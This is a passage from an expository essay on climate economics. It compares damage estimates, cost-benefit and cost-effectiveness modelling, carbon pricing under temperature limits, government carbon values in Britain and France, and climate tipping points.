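The choice of statistical method matters even when economists survey much the same studies. According to Howard and Sterner, the DICE-2023 article's preferred method gives a total loss of 3.1% at 3°C, and an alternative method in the same article gives 9.0%. The economist Richard Tol, a longtime sceptic of high damage estimates, published his own updated survey in 2024. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* uses a survey of 69 estimates, apparently Tol's, whose best-fitting function gives a loss of about 2.1%, as low as Nordhaus's 2018 figure. Tol found that studies linking growth to the level of temperature give conflicting results on whether warming helps or harms. Still, his central estimate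 is negative at every level of warming, and he considers bad surprises more likely than good ones.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that historical data can settle this dispute. The effect of temperature on an economy varies between places and as countries get richer, and there are too few observations to estimate all of that variation. Researchers have to assume that some of it doesn't exist, and when Curtin and Burgess repeated prominent studies, modest changes in the assumptions changed the results substantially. They add that this is no reason to dismiss the harm from emissions.

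Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, is more confident. He co-wrote the critique that exposed the problem with the Uzbek data, yet he argues that research on output, health, conflict, food, disasters and migration together points to substantial and unequal losses. Agreement across separate fields is better evidence than one regression on world output. It supports the claim that damages are large, but a modeler can't use it to choose between 3% and 10%.

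### Which inputs matter most

Van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren did 405 model runs to measure how much each input contributes to the spread of results. The runs covered every combination of three damage functions, three rates of pure time preference, three levels of abatement cost, three strengths of climate response and five scenarios for the world economy. The low damage function came from DICE-2016, the medium one from Howard and Sterner, and the high one from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel.

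Damages accounted for 58% of the variation in the optimum, pure time preference for 15% and abatement costs for 14%. Hänsel and colleagues had found that discounting mattered most. The results differ largely because the teams varied different inputs. Hänsel and colleagues tried 173 views on discounting but only one new damage function in their main results. The 58% figure also depends on giving three quite different damage functions equal weight, and adding Bilal and Känzig's much higher damages would probably raise it.

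With medium damages, the optimum still runs from 1.1 to 3.5°C, depending mainly on the discount rate and abatement costs. In a middle-of-the-road economic scenario with pure time preference of only 0.1%, the optimum stays at or below 2.5°C even if abatement costs are high. In a scenario of fast growth powered by fossil fuels, it can reach 4.5°C. Van der Wijst and colleagues conclude that the studies supporting 2°C had used too narrow a range of inputs. However, they took their abatement costs from a 2014 IPCC assessment. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since then, which makes the high-cost runs and their warm optima less believable.

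Holding warming to 2°C can be better than having no climate policy even if another target would be better still. Compared with no policy, the benefits of holding warming to 2°C exceed the costs in 95% of the runs with medium or high damages, but in only 40% with the old DICE damages.

The optimum also depends on how risk is treated. Most of these models calculate one future at a time, as if the decision-maker knew which inputs were right. Hänsel and colleagues point out that keeping warming below 2°C with 95% certainty would take stricter policies than their main runs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for policies that work well under several damage functions at once, which leads to faster emission cuts. Such policies protect against the possibility that the high damage estimates are right, but whether that protection is worth the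 extra cost is again a judgment about risk.

### Is 2°C a robust result?

Whether these models support 2°C depends on the damages and discount rate used. With the damages of 6.7% that Hänsel and colleagues used, even Nordhaus's discounting leads to 2.0°C. With the 3.1% in DICE-2023, a constant discount rate of 2% still gives 2.2°C, so reaching 2°C requires a lower rate. Someone who accepts both the lower damages and a rate of 4% or more has no reason, within these models, to choose 2°C over 2.6°C, and the models can't show that either input is wrong.

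The case against the old 3.5°C optimum is firmer. Correcting the climate module alone lowers the optimum by half a degree, and this correction doesn't depend on any view about damages or future generations. Raising damages, counting deaths and lowering the discount rate each reduce it further. To get back to 3.5°C, a modeler now has to combine several inputs that favor weak policy, such as high abatement costs and a high discount rate.

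The low optima also rest on an outdated starting point. Hänsel and colleagues' model starts in 2020 and lets emissions fall quickly from there. Emissions have not fallen since then, and human-induced warming is already close to 1.4°C. Running the model from today would probably give a somewhat higher optimum, because the cheapest years for starting the cuts have passed. Reaching 1.4°C in 2100 would now mean overshooting that level and paying to bring the temperature back down.

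## Cost-effectiveness analysis: the cheapest route to a fixed limit

Economists who rerun DICE with new inputs are trying to find the best limit on warming. Most studies of how to cut emissions instead use cost-effectiveness analysis, a method for finding the cheapest way to meet a given limit. The IPCC's *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* explains that these studies leave out the economic damage from warming and therefore the benefit of avoiding it.

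Suppose ten possible emissions paths keep warming below 2°C. The tolerable windows approach would keep all ten and leave the choice to politicians, while cost-effectiveness analysis would select only the cheapest. Cost-benefit analysis would also consider paths that end at 1.7°C or 2.6°C, and might select none of the ten.

In its simplest form, the problem is to

minimize Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, subject to Σ Eₜ ≤ B.

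Cₜ is the cost of cutting emissions in year t, r is the discount rate, Eₜ is what the world still emits that year, and B is the carbon budget. The formula has no term for damage, so an extra tonne matters only because it uses up some of the budget.

### Models built from technologies

DICE has a single abatement cost curve for the whole world, while process-based models describe the individual technologies that produce and use energy. MESSAGEix, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, traces energy from its source to the service it provides, for example from an oil field through a refinery to a car trip. It finds the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand for these services within limits the user sets. A linked land-use model, GLOBIOM, covers emissions from farms and forests and the effects of growing crops for fuel.

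REMIND, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, divides the world into 12 regions and includes more than 50 technologies for converting and distributing energy. It maximizes discounted welfare rather than minimizing cost. But Baumstark, Bauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *REMIND2.1* that it leaves out climate damage by default, so the best path under a carbon budget is the one that meets the budget with the least loss of welfare. To find that path, the modelers run REMIND with a trial carbon price, add up the emissions, adjust the price and repeat until the total matches the budget.

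Both models assume that emissions cuts happen when and where they are cheapest. In its standard mode, REMIND also assumes that investors know all future prices. Baumstark and colleagues call the results benchmarks, not forecasts, and real policies will usually cost more.

### Why the carbon price rises so fast

Under a budget, a tonne emitted in 2030 uses up as much as a tonne emitted in 2050. Suppose that avoiding one more tonne costs $100 in either year and that the discount rate is 5%. The $100 spent in 2050 counts as only $38 in 2030, so the world saves $62 by emitting the tonne in 2030 and avoiding an extra one in 2050. Such swaps keep paying until the last tonne avoided in 2050 costs $265, which is worth exactly $100 in 2030. On the cheapest path, the carbon price therefore rises at the discount rate:

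pₜ = p₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ

Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who worked out in 1931 how a mine owner should spread output over time. The carbon budget is like the ore in the mine. The carbon price is the budget's shadow price, meaning the gain from being able to emit one more tonne.

The discount rate then determines how much of the emissions reduction the model postpones. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) notes that rates of 7 to 9% are common for investment decisions and rates of 1 to 3% for questions of fairness between generations. At 8%, the carbon price doubles every nine years, and at 2%, every 35 years.

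Suppose the world can cut emissions only in 2030 and 2050 and must avoid 30 billion tonnes in total. Each billion tonnes avoided in a year adds $10 to that year's carbon price. At a discount rate of 5%, the cheapest plan is to avoid 8 billion tonnes in 2030 at a price of $82 and 22 billion in 2050 at $218. At 2%, it is to avoid 12 billion tonnes in 2030 at $121 and 18 billion in 2050 at $179. The IPCC reports the same pattern in large models, where a lower discount rate raises the carbon price in the near term and lowers it later. In practice, the price only roughly follows the rule. For example, REMIND by default starts poorer regions at a lower price and lets regional prices converge by 2050.

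A carbon price based on damages, the social cost of carbon (SCC), rises more slowly. A tonne emitted a year from now does almost the same damage as one emitted today, except that it misses the first year's, D₁:

next year's SCC = (1 + r) × this year's SCC − D₁

Each year, the price therefore grows by the discount rate, less the damage from the year that drops out. If a tonne does $1 of damage every year forever and the discount rate is 2%, the social cost is $50 this year. Next year it is $50 × 1.02 − $1, which is again $50. Under a budget, a price of $50 would rise to about $91 in 30 years at the same discount rate.

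In DICE, damages grow with temperature and output, so the carbon price rises too. On the optimal path in DICE-2023, it rises 2.8% a year, from $50 in 2020 to $115 in 2050. A budget price rising at the model's near-term discount rate of 4.5% would have started at only about $31 to reach $115 in 2050. A cost-effectiveness analysis with a high discount rate can therefore imply less effort today than a cost-benefit analysis, even when its final target is stricter.

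### What the limits cost

The IPCC's last full assessment of these costs appeared in 2022. It compared world output in 2050 with what output would be under the policies in place at the end of 2020. The IPCC gives these ranges, each covering the middle half of the model results:

| Limit on warming | Output lost in 2050 | Growth lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C, with better than a two-in-three chance | 1.3–2.7% | 0.04–0.09 points |
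| 1.5°C in 2100, after a high overshoot | 1.6–2.8% | 0.05–0.09 points |
| 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot | 2.6–4.2% | 0.09–0.14 points |

In all of these pathways, the world economy at least doubles between 2020 and 2050. If it exactly doubled, growing by 2.3% a year, the world would reach a given level of output about 7 to 14 months later under the 2°C limit, and one to two years later under the strict 1.5°C limit.

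The figures leave out climate damage, both with the limits and under weak policy. The weak-policy scenario warms more, but its output isn't reduced to reflect the damage, so the net cost of the limits looks larger than it is. But the ranges may also be too low, because they exclude model runs that couldn't meet the target and so produced no cost estimate. The IPCC notes that in some models, warming cannot return to 1.5°C by 2100 if governments do no more before 2030 than they had pledged by 2021.

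The assumed starting date is a bigger problem. The 2°C figures assume coordinated global action from 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. The strict 1.5°C pathways peak at about 1.6°C, below the 1.7 to 1.8°C that the UN Environment Programme now considers the lowest peak still possible. The 2.6 to 4.2% cost estimate therefore applies to pathways that can no longer be followed.

The IPCC concludes with medium confidence that the benefits of holding warming to 2°C exceed the costs unless damages are near the low end of the estimates or the discount rate is high. It found too little evidence to make a similar statement about 1.5°C. The exception in the underlying chapter is narrower, requiring both low damages and a rate of pure time preference that is typically above 1.5%. The chapter's evidence includes the studies by Hänsel's, Glanemann's and van der Wijst's teams, so the IPCC's conclusion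 isn't independent support for them.

Newer comparisons, including the three-model study by Wijst and colleagues, support the same conclusion. In 2025, the Boston Consulting Group and the University of Cambridge estimated that mitigation and adaptation would take 1 to 2% of cumulative world output, while 3°C of warming could cost up to 34%, according to Semafor's *Climate change could slash global GDP by a third by century's end*. The ratio of damages to costs is much less certain than it looks, because 34% is the top of a range and damage estimates vary widely.

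### Limits that apply only in 2100

For years, most modelers applied their limit to the end of the century. They capped total emissions up to 2100, or the warming effect of greenhouse gases in that year, and computed the cheapest path. In 2019, Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues showed in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* that this design, combined with discounting, makes it cheapest in virtually all the resulting scenarios to meet the 2100 limit by exceeding it first and removing carbon dioxide from the air afterwards.

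The IPCC puts the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines and storing it at $100 to $300 a tonne. At a discount rate of 5%, paying $300 in 2080 counts as $26 in 2030. The program will therefore skip any cut in 2030 that costs more than $26 a tonne and schedule removal for 2080 instead. At 2%, the cut-off is $111. Because the model leaves out climate damage, the extra warming in the decades between adds nothing to the total cost.

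People living through those decades would bear the extra heat, and their children would have to pay for the removal. If the technology turned out to be unavailable at the necessary scale, it would be too late to make the earlier cuts. *How to avoid 'unfair and risky' climate change scenarios*, a Carbon Brief article about the new design by its developers, adds that temporarily crossing the limit may not be consistent with the text of the Paris Agreement.

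Rogelj and colleagues propose to cap peak warming instead. The modeler makes three separate choices:

- The year in which net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, which is roughly when warming peaks. Their own runs use 2050, 2060 and 2070.
- The total emitted before that year, which largely determines how high the peak is.
- The amount removed each year afterwards, from nothing to 11 billion tonnes, which determines whether the temperature then stays level or falls.

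With this design, later removal can't justify a higher peak, and the discount rate has little influence on the temperature path. Removal is also slow. At about 0.5°C per trillion tonnes of CO2, removing 11 billion tonnes every year would take almost 20 years to lower the temperature by 0.1°C.

Capping peak warming still requires unproven technology. Under middle-of-the-road economic assumptions, none of the team's runs without carbon capture and storage could meet the constraints. But modelers can now limit these technologies without changing the temperature goal. For instance, among runs that remove a net total of about 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the use of carbon capture varies by a factor of five.

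Avoiding overshoot costs more at first. The IPCC cites a study by van der Wijst and others in which ruling out net removal raised total discounted costs by 5 to 14% under medium assumptions. With high damages and a low discount rate, the extra cost disappeared. The IPCC also cites Riahi and others, who find that for a 2°C target the loss of output in 2100 is 5 to 70% smaller without overshoot. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 3* concludes that exceeding 1.5°C is likely to cost much more overall than staying below it. It finds the opposite only with very low damages, no side benefits from cutting emissions and a high discount rate, a combination it describes as highly unlikely.

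REMIND's developers have adopted the peak budget. Their standard 1.5°C scenario still lets warming peak slightly above the limit, then removes a net 100 to 200 billion tonnes by 2100. The UN Environment Programme currently estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes. Warming can no longer be held to a peak of 1.5°C, so any modeler who keeps that target has to allow some overshoot, but can still state how much.

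Another way to account for the harm done in the hotter decades on the way to the target is to keep the limit and add climate damage to the costs the model minimizes. The IPCC reports that studies of this kind recommend stricter near-term cuts.

### Who should choose the target?

A modeler can calculate a cost-effective path to 1.6°C or 3°C as readily as to 2°C. If a limit required a carbon price of $5,000 a tonne, the cheapest path to it would still count as cost-effective. Critics can object that the method hides the most important value judgment by taking the target as given. A reader who sees "the least-cost path to 2°C" may think economists have found 2°C to be the right limit, when they have only assumed it.

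Defenders can reply that this judgment belongs outside the model because legislatures, not economists, have the authority to make it. The IPCC adds that it is difficult in practice to price every climate impact and to sum costs and benefits across people whose values differ. It recommends cost-effectiveness analysis as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis.

I find no good answer to this reply where legislators know what each target would cost.

 

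An analyst can estimate the cost of several limits, as the IPCC did, and show legislators that meeting a 1.5°C limit costs up to twice as much as meeting a 2°C limit. Legislators still have to weigh that cost against the benefits, but they do it by voting instead of using a formula.

The reply is weaker for the Paris goal, which governments negotiated but left partly open. Rogelj and colleagues note that nobody has quantified "well below 2°C", and that the agreement doesn't settle whether 1.5°C applies to the peak or only to the long run. Modelers have to fill these gaps before they can run their models. When they applied the limit only in 2100 and discounted later costs, overshoot came out as the best policy, although no legislature had voted for it. A legislature that wants to set a climate target itself therefore has to decide the highest acceptable peak, the required chance of staying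 below it, and how much carbon removal later generations should have to pay for, as well as a number of degrees.

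## What a hard limit implies about the value of avoided harm

An economist can use the cost of a 2°C limit to work out how much the avoided harm would have to be worth to justify it, even though legislators can vote for the limit without putting a value on that harm. If the last measure needed to stay below 2°C costs $200 for each tonne of emissions it avoids, the limit is justified only if avoiding a tonne is worth at least $200.

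The calculation uses the limit's shadow price, which is the welfare people would gain from loosening the limit by one unit. The shadow price is zero if the world would have stayed below the limit anyway. Otherwise the limit binds, and its shadow price is positive. An economist could then drop the limit and add its shadow price to the ordinary damage from each unit of warming, and the best outcome would be the same temperature. This correspondence between limits and prices is called duality.

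### An illustration with one period

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the world chooses its level of warming, T, only once, and would warm by 4°C without any climate policy. Both kinds of loss are percentages of output:

damages = 0.3467 × T²

abatement cost = 0.72 × (4 − T)²

The damage function comes from DICE-2023, and the abatement cost function is hypothetical. At the optimum, the cost of avoiding a little more warming equals the damage it prevents, so 0.6934 × T = 1.44 × (4 − T), which gives warming (T) of 2.7°C. Damages are then 2.5% of output, and abatement costs are 1.2%.

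Now suppose a legislature sets a limit of 2°C. At that temperature, avoiding more warming costs 2.88% of output per degree but prevents damage of only 1.39% per degree. The difference of 1.49% per degree is the shadow price. The limit raises the combined cost of damages and abatement from 3.7% to 4.3% of output, an increase of about half a percent of output.

Several beliefs about harm would lead an optimizer to choose 2°C without any limit:

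- Each degree of warming does an extra 1.49% of harm that the damage function leaves out.
- Damages are about twice as high at every temperature, or 6.5% of output at 3°C instead of 3.1%.
- The damage function is right up to 2°C, but beyond that point each further degree costs at least 2.88% of output.

We can't infer from the limit alone which of these its supporters believe, if any. It implies a minimum for the harm just above 2°C but little about the harm at higher temperatures. Someone who supports the limit could think that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 5% or by 50%. In this example, they only need to think that the harm from additional warming roughly doubles at 2°C. They don't need to assume the extreme damage function that Kvale and colleagues described, with no harm below the limit and enormous harm above it.

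### The 2°C limit in DICE-2023

Barrage and Nordhaus made the same comparison in the full model. They kept the damages, costs and discounting of their cost-benefit run and added a requirement that warming never exceed 2°C. The working paper and the final article give these results:

| Result | Working paper, optimum | Working paper, 2°C limit | Final article, optimum | Final article, 2°C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
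| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | $53 | $85 | $50 | $75 |
| Present value of consumption (trillions) | $6,373 | $6,349 | $6,659 | $6,647 |

In Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper, the limit therefore costs $24 trillion, or 0.4% of the total. In the final article, it costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2%. These shares are small, but both runs assume that every country takes part and cuts emissions at the lowest cost.

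The limit raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 even though the world doesn't reach 2°C until decades later. A tonne emitted in 2020 still contributes to warming when the temperature reaches the limit, so someone then has to avoid another tonne to offset it. The 2020 value includes the discounted cost of avoiding that tonne. In the final article, the gap between the two social costs grows from $25 in 2020 to $88 in 2050, or about 4.3% a year. That is close to the model's discount rate, as expected from Hotelling's rule for a limited budget.

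Barrage and Nordhaus interpret a tight temperature limit as equivalent to a damage function with a sharp kink at the limit, beyond which damages are much higher. The standard damage function has no kink at 2°C, which is why the optimum without a limit is warmer.

A kink affects policy differently from higher damages at every temperature, though. The working paper includes a run without a limit in which damages at 3°C are 9% of output, about three times the standard figure. Warming in 2100 is 1.9°C, almost the same as with the 2°C limit, but the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $132 instead of $85. With tripled damages, warming does more harm from the beginning, so the model cuts emissions sooner, by 67% in 2050 instead of 58%. The temperature also falls to about 1.7°C by 2150, while it stays at 2°C in the run with the limit. Although a limit and a steeper damage function can lead to exactly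 the same outcome in the one-period illustration, over many decades they can lead to about the same temperature in 2100 but very different social costs for a tonne emitted today.

### Governments that take carbon values from targets

Some governments use the shadow price in everyday decisions. When officials assess a new road or a heating subsidy, they need a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide it adds or avoids, and they can derive that value from a climate target instead of from estimates of damage.

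Britain has tried both methods. Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007) set out a value for carbon emissions, for government use, that started from the social cost of carbon in the Stern Review. The UK government (2009) replaced it with a value based on the cost of meeting emissions targets. Officials work out how far emissions have to fall and value each tonne at the cost per tonne of the most expensive measure needed.

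The current method dates from the UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), which followed the adoption of the net-zero target for 2050. Officials took the median carbon price for 2040, £326 a tonne, from the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways with low overshoot, and assumed that the value grows by 1.5% a year before and after 2040. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the current central value as £273 for 2025 and £398 for 2050, in 2022 prices. It also gives the example of a change to a discount on energy bills that added £70 million in carbon costs, which the government accepted because the discount reduced fuel poverty.

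France also starts from its targets. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) describes the official value as a way to find the cheapest route to cutting gross emissions by 50% from 1990 levels by 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality by 2050. It warns against treating the value as a recommended tax. If the value is €256 a tonne, a rail project that avoids emissions at €200 a tonne is worth doing for the climate alone, and one that costs €300 a tonne needs other benefits to justify it.

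The €256 is the French value for 2025, in 2023 prices. A government-appointed commission raised it from €187 when the draft climate strategy tightened the 2030 target from a 40% to a 50% cut in emissions (France Stratégie, 2025). The value then grows at France's official discount rate of 3.2% a year until 2060, as Hotelling's rule would suggest, and reaches about €560 in 2050. British officials chose a much slower rise because their national targets require more of the emissions cuts early on.

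The French value rose by 37% without any new evidence that a tonne does more harm. A value derived from a target therefore can't be evidence that the target is a good one. If a minister defended the 50% cut by multiplying the avoided tonnes by €256 and calling the result the cut's benefit, the argument would be circular, because a looser target would have produced a lower value.

### The dispute over which price to use

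In 2021, Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the United States should also evaluate its climate policies with a target-based price. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) summarize the case for this approach, which is that economists know too little about damages to estimate the social cost of carbon credibly, and that people may have duties to future generations and to nature that no estimate can capture. On this view, it is better to choose a goal on scientific and moral grounds and then find the cheapest way to reach it.

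Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon*, propose a more limited version. They start from a target date for net-zero emissions and estimate only the carbon prices needed over the next few years to stay on course. This avoids the uncertainty about climate damages and postpones estimating prices for the distant future.

Aldy and colleagues, four American economists, think the United States should keep and improve the social cost of carbon, which federal agencies used in 60 regulatory analyses between 2008 and 2019. They make four objections to target-based prices.

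Their first objection is that the price depends on a political decision. The first Trump administration had no climate target, so its target-based price would have been zero. Analysts can also lower the price by assuming that other policies will help. When Britain's target for 2050 was an 80% cut, its analysts assumed that the country would buy emission reductions abroad after 2030.

A damage-based price has since proved vulnerable too. Aldy and colleagues noted that the first Trump administration had reduced the official estimate, by using a 7% discount rate and excluding damages outside the country, but had not questioned using one. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the interagency group that produced the federal estimate and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal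 permitting and regulatory decisions. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. An administration that wants no carbon price can abandon the damage estimate as easily as the target. Britain's target is at least written into law, so a government would have to change the law to drop it.

The second objection is that target-based prices rely on technologies that are not yet commercially available, such as power stations that burn plant matter and capture the carbon dioxide. In one IPCC report, the carbon prices needed for 1.5°C ranged from $135 to $5,500 a tonne. British officials also faced differing estimates in 2021, when the government's own model gave a 2040 price of £576 a tonne and the IPCC median for the same temperature goal was £326. They added a range of plus or minus 50%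 to the official values.

Aldy and colleagues also found that target-based prices for 2°C varied more than the US government's damage-based estimates. The government's estimates all came from one official exercise, though, and published damage-based estimates vary much more. Bilal and Känzig's estimate, for example, is over 20 times the $50 on the optimal path in DICE-2023. Precision therefore doesn't settle the dispute in favor of either method.

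The remaining objections to a target-based price concern law and international cooperation. American agencies often have to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and in 2008 a federal court ruled that fuel economy standards must account for the benefits of reducing carbon dioxide. A target-based price measures only costs, so it may not satisfy such requirements. It also depends on each country's own target, whereas the social cost of carbon includes damage everywhere. If one country's price is $300 a tonne and another's is $20, the first will pay for expensive cuts while the second passes up cheaper ones. They would avoid this waste if both used the same global estimate of damages.

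The better choice depends on the decision. A ministry that has to meet a legal target needs the target-based price, because a lower value would lead it to approve too many projects that emit carbon. A legislature deciding whether the target is worth its cost needs an estimate of the damage, even an uncertain one.

### Are the two methods the same?

Every binding limit has a matching price on harm, so guardrails and cost-benefit analysis are equivalent once people know the costs and damages. But governments have to choose a policy before then, and the two methods respond differently to surprises.

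Return to the one-period illustration and suppose that abatement turns out to cost half as much as people expected, or twice as much. Each rule below leads to 2°C if their expectations are right, except the last, which is the ordinary optimum:

| Rule | Half the expected cost | Expected cost | Twice the expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at or below 2°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |
| Add 1.49% of output per degree to damages | 1.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.8°C |
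| Use damages of 6.5% at 3°C | 1.3°C | 2.0°C | 2.7°C |
| Use ordinary damages | 2.0°C | 2.7°C | 3.2°C |

A limit fixes the temperature, so the implied value of avoided harm changes with the cost of abatement. The shadow price is 0.05% of output per degree if abatement is cheap and 4.37% if it is expensive, although warming does the same damage in both cases. With a fixed price on harm, the temperature would change instead.

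A fixed temperature limit is the better response if a disaster really begins just above 2°C. If harm rises smoothly, it is wasteful to avoid the last tenth of a degree whatever the cost, and equally wasteful to stop at 2°C when limiting warming further is cheap. Limits have another problem when people expect to learn more about the risk.

The methods also differ in who supplies the value. With a guardrail, economists can calculate it only after politicians have chosen the limit, and the politicians may never have had that value in mind. A law against child labor also has a shadow price, the output that factories lose because of it, but its supporters didn't arrive at the law by deciding that a childhood is worth that much. Similarly, a voter who thinks that rich countries have no right to flood an island may support a 2°C limit without any view on damage as a share of output. The shadow price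 is the cost of her principle, and she may reconsider if it is very high.

The correspondence breaks down completely when no policy can meet the limit. Barrage and Nordhaus also tried a limit of 1.5°C, and they report in the final article that emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. That would require either a fall in output of about 75% or implausibly fast emission cuts, so they treat the limit as infeasible. The social cost of carbon in that run is $3,557 a tonne for 2020. This number reflects the collapse in output needed to meet the limit in the model, not the value that supporters of 1.5°C place on a tonne. A government that put a very high price on warming would cut emissions as fast as it could and accept the resulting temperature, but an impossible limit gives a government no such guidance.

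### A limit with damages priced below it

Governments can also combine the two methods. Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries*, propose keeping a fixed limit and weighing costs against damages at every level below it. The group includes the climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and Johan Rockström, who developed the concept of planetary boundaries, or limits on human pressure on the Earth.

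In the model, people benefit from an activity that pollutes. Pollution accumulates, nature removes some of it each year, and what remains does damage. The optimal policy maximizes discounted benefits minus damages while keeping accumulated pollution within the limit. Both older methods are special cases. If the limit never binds, the result is the ordinary cost-benefit optimum. If it binds and the modeler sets damages to zero, the result is the cheapest path to the limit, as in cost-effectiveness analysis.

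The model also shows how damages change the timing of cuts. Until pollution reaches the limit, the price of emitting one more unit grows at this yearly rate:

growth rate of the price = r + δ + δ′Z − D′/p

Here r is the discount rate, Z is accumulated pollution, δ is the share of it that nature removes each year, D′ is the yearly damage from one more unit of accumulated pollution, and p is the current price. The term δ′Z is negative if nature removes a smaller share as pollution builds up, which happens when warming reduces the ability of forests and oceans to absorb carbon.

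Suppose the carbon price has to reach $300 in 30 years, when a clean substitute becomes competitive, and ignore natural removal of carbon from the air. At a discount rate of 4%, the price starts at about $92 in a model that ignores damages. If each year's damage equals 1% of the price, the price grows by only 3% a year and has to start at about $124. Counting damages therefore leads to more emissions cuts early on under the same limit.

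The combined method can also yield an optimum below the warming limit. If abatement in the one-period illustration cost only a quarter as much as assumed, the optimum would be about 1.4°C and the 2°C limit would have no effect. A cost-effectiveness analysis would still give 2°C.

Sureth and colleagues accept that, in theory, a cost-benefit analysis with a complete damage function would include tipping points and catastrophes, making a separate limit unnecessary. They argue for a limit because real studies include only harms for which researchers have enough evidence. Such studies also leave out unexpected good outcomes, but society is probably more averse to a catastrophe than it is attracted to an equally large windfall. On this view, the limit accounts for catastrophic losses that the damage function omits because nobody can estimate them.

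This division of labor is reasonable, and it makes the cost of the limit easier to see. In PIK's *A new approach to assessing policies in the climate crisis* (2023), Edenhofer says the approach clarifies which options are open and shows that avoiding damage adds to welfare just as producing goods does. He also says it presents climate policy as an economic trade-off rather than a demand of natural science. That is true only below the limit, since the model allows no trade-off at the limit itself.

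The combined method also requires people to settle two disputes, one over the limit and one over the damage function. And it doesn't help when the limit can't be met. The DICE-2023 runs with temperature limits already combine the two, and the 1.5°C run still failed.

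## Tipping points, planetary boundaries and catastrophic losses

An optimizer would choose a 2°C limit only if warming does more harm than the usual damage functions imply, at least beyond 2°C. Tipping points could be the reason. The argument for staying below a fixed temperature because of them has four premises:

1. There is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself.
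2. People can't undo the change.
3. The change would be very costly.
4. Scientists know roughly where the threshold is.

The evidence that such thresholds exist is good. Their location and their cost are much less certain.

### Where the thresholds are

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) combined evidence from ancient climates, observations and models in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, the most thorough review so far. They call a change a tipping point only if it sustains itself beyond a certain level of warming. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past a certain point, the melting continues even if the world stops warming.

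They list sixteen tipping points, nine that matter for the whole planet and seven that matter mainly for particular regions. These are ten of them:

| Tipping point | Best estimate | Range | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | 10 years |
| Abrupt thaw of permafrost | 1.5°C | 1–2.3°C | 200 years |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 10,000 years |
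| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | 2,000 years |
| End of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 years |
| Loss of mountain glaciers | 2°C | 1.5–3°C | 200 years |
| Collapse of low-lying East Antarctic ice | 3°C | 2–6°C | 2,000 years |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | 100 years |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | 50 years |
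| Collapse of permafrost | 4°C | 3–6°C | 50 years |

Nothing in the table singles out 2°C. Six of the sixteen best estimates are below it, so the world would probably cross several thresholds even if warming stayed within that limit. Human-induced warming of 1.37°C is already within five of the ranges. Staying below all of them would have required limiting warming to 0.8°C, which the world passed years ago.

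Some well-known changes don't appear on the list because they have no overall threshold. Arctic summer sea ice shrinks in proportion to total emissions, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues find no point beyond which the loss would continue by itself. Methane hydrates, frozen methane deposits under the seabed, may tip one by one, but at different temperatures, so the total release grows roughly in step with warming. The sea ice guardrail that Bossy and colleagues found so hard to meet therefore protects something that declines steadily.

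The estimates have also changed a lot. In 2008, researchers thought the West Antarctic ice sheet would tip somewhere between 3.5 and 5.5°C. The current range is 1 to 3°C, which doesn't overlap with the old one. A government that had relied on the older estimate would have considered 3°C safe. For the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north, the range used to be 3.5 to 5.5°C and is now more than three times as wide. A few model runs show a collapse below 2°C, most models show only a gradual decline, and the IPCC judges that the models are generally too stable.

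The best estimate of the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs fell from 1.5°C of warming in 2022 to 1.2°C in 2025. The 2025 estimate, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, comes from the Global Tipping Points Report's *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025). It puts current warming at about 1.35°C and concludes that the reefs have already passed their tipping point. The National Oceanography Centre (2025) describes the reefs as passing it now, at about 1.4°C. A limit of 1.5°C, based on the 2022 estimate, would have been too high to protect them.

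A temperature limit alone may not protect the Amazon, whatever its level, because deforestation can also cause dieback. Researchers originally expected widespread dieback at 3 to 4°C of warming or after the loss of 40% of the forest. With warming and deforestation happening together, clearing 20 to 25% might be enough, and people have already cleared about 17%. Thresholds can also depend on each other. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022) warns that such interactions can lower the temperatures at which individual parts of the climate system start to destabilize.

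### How long "irreversible" lasts

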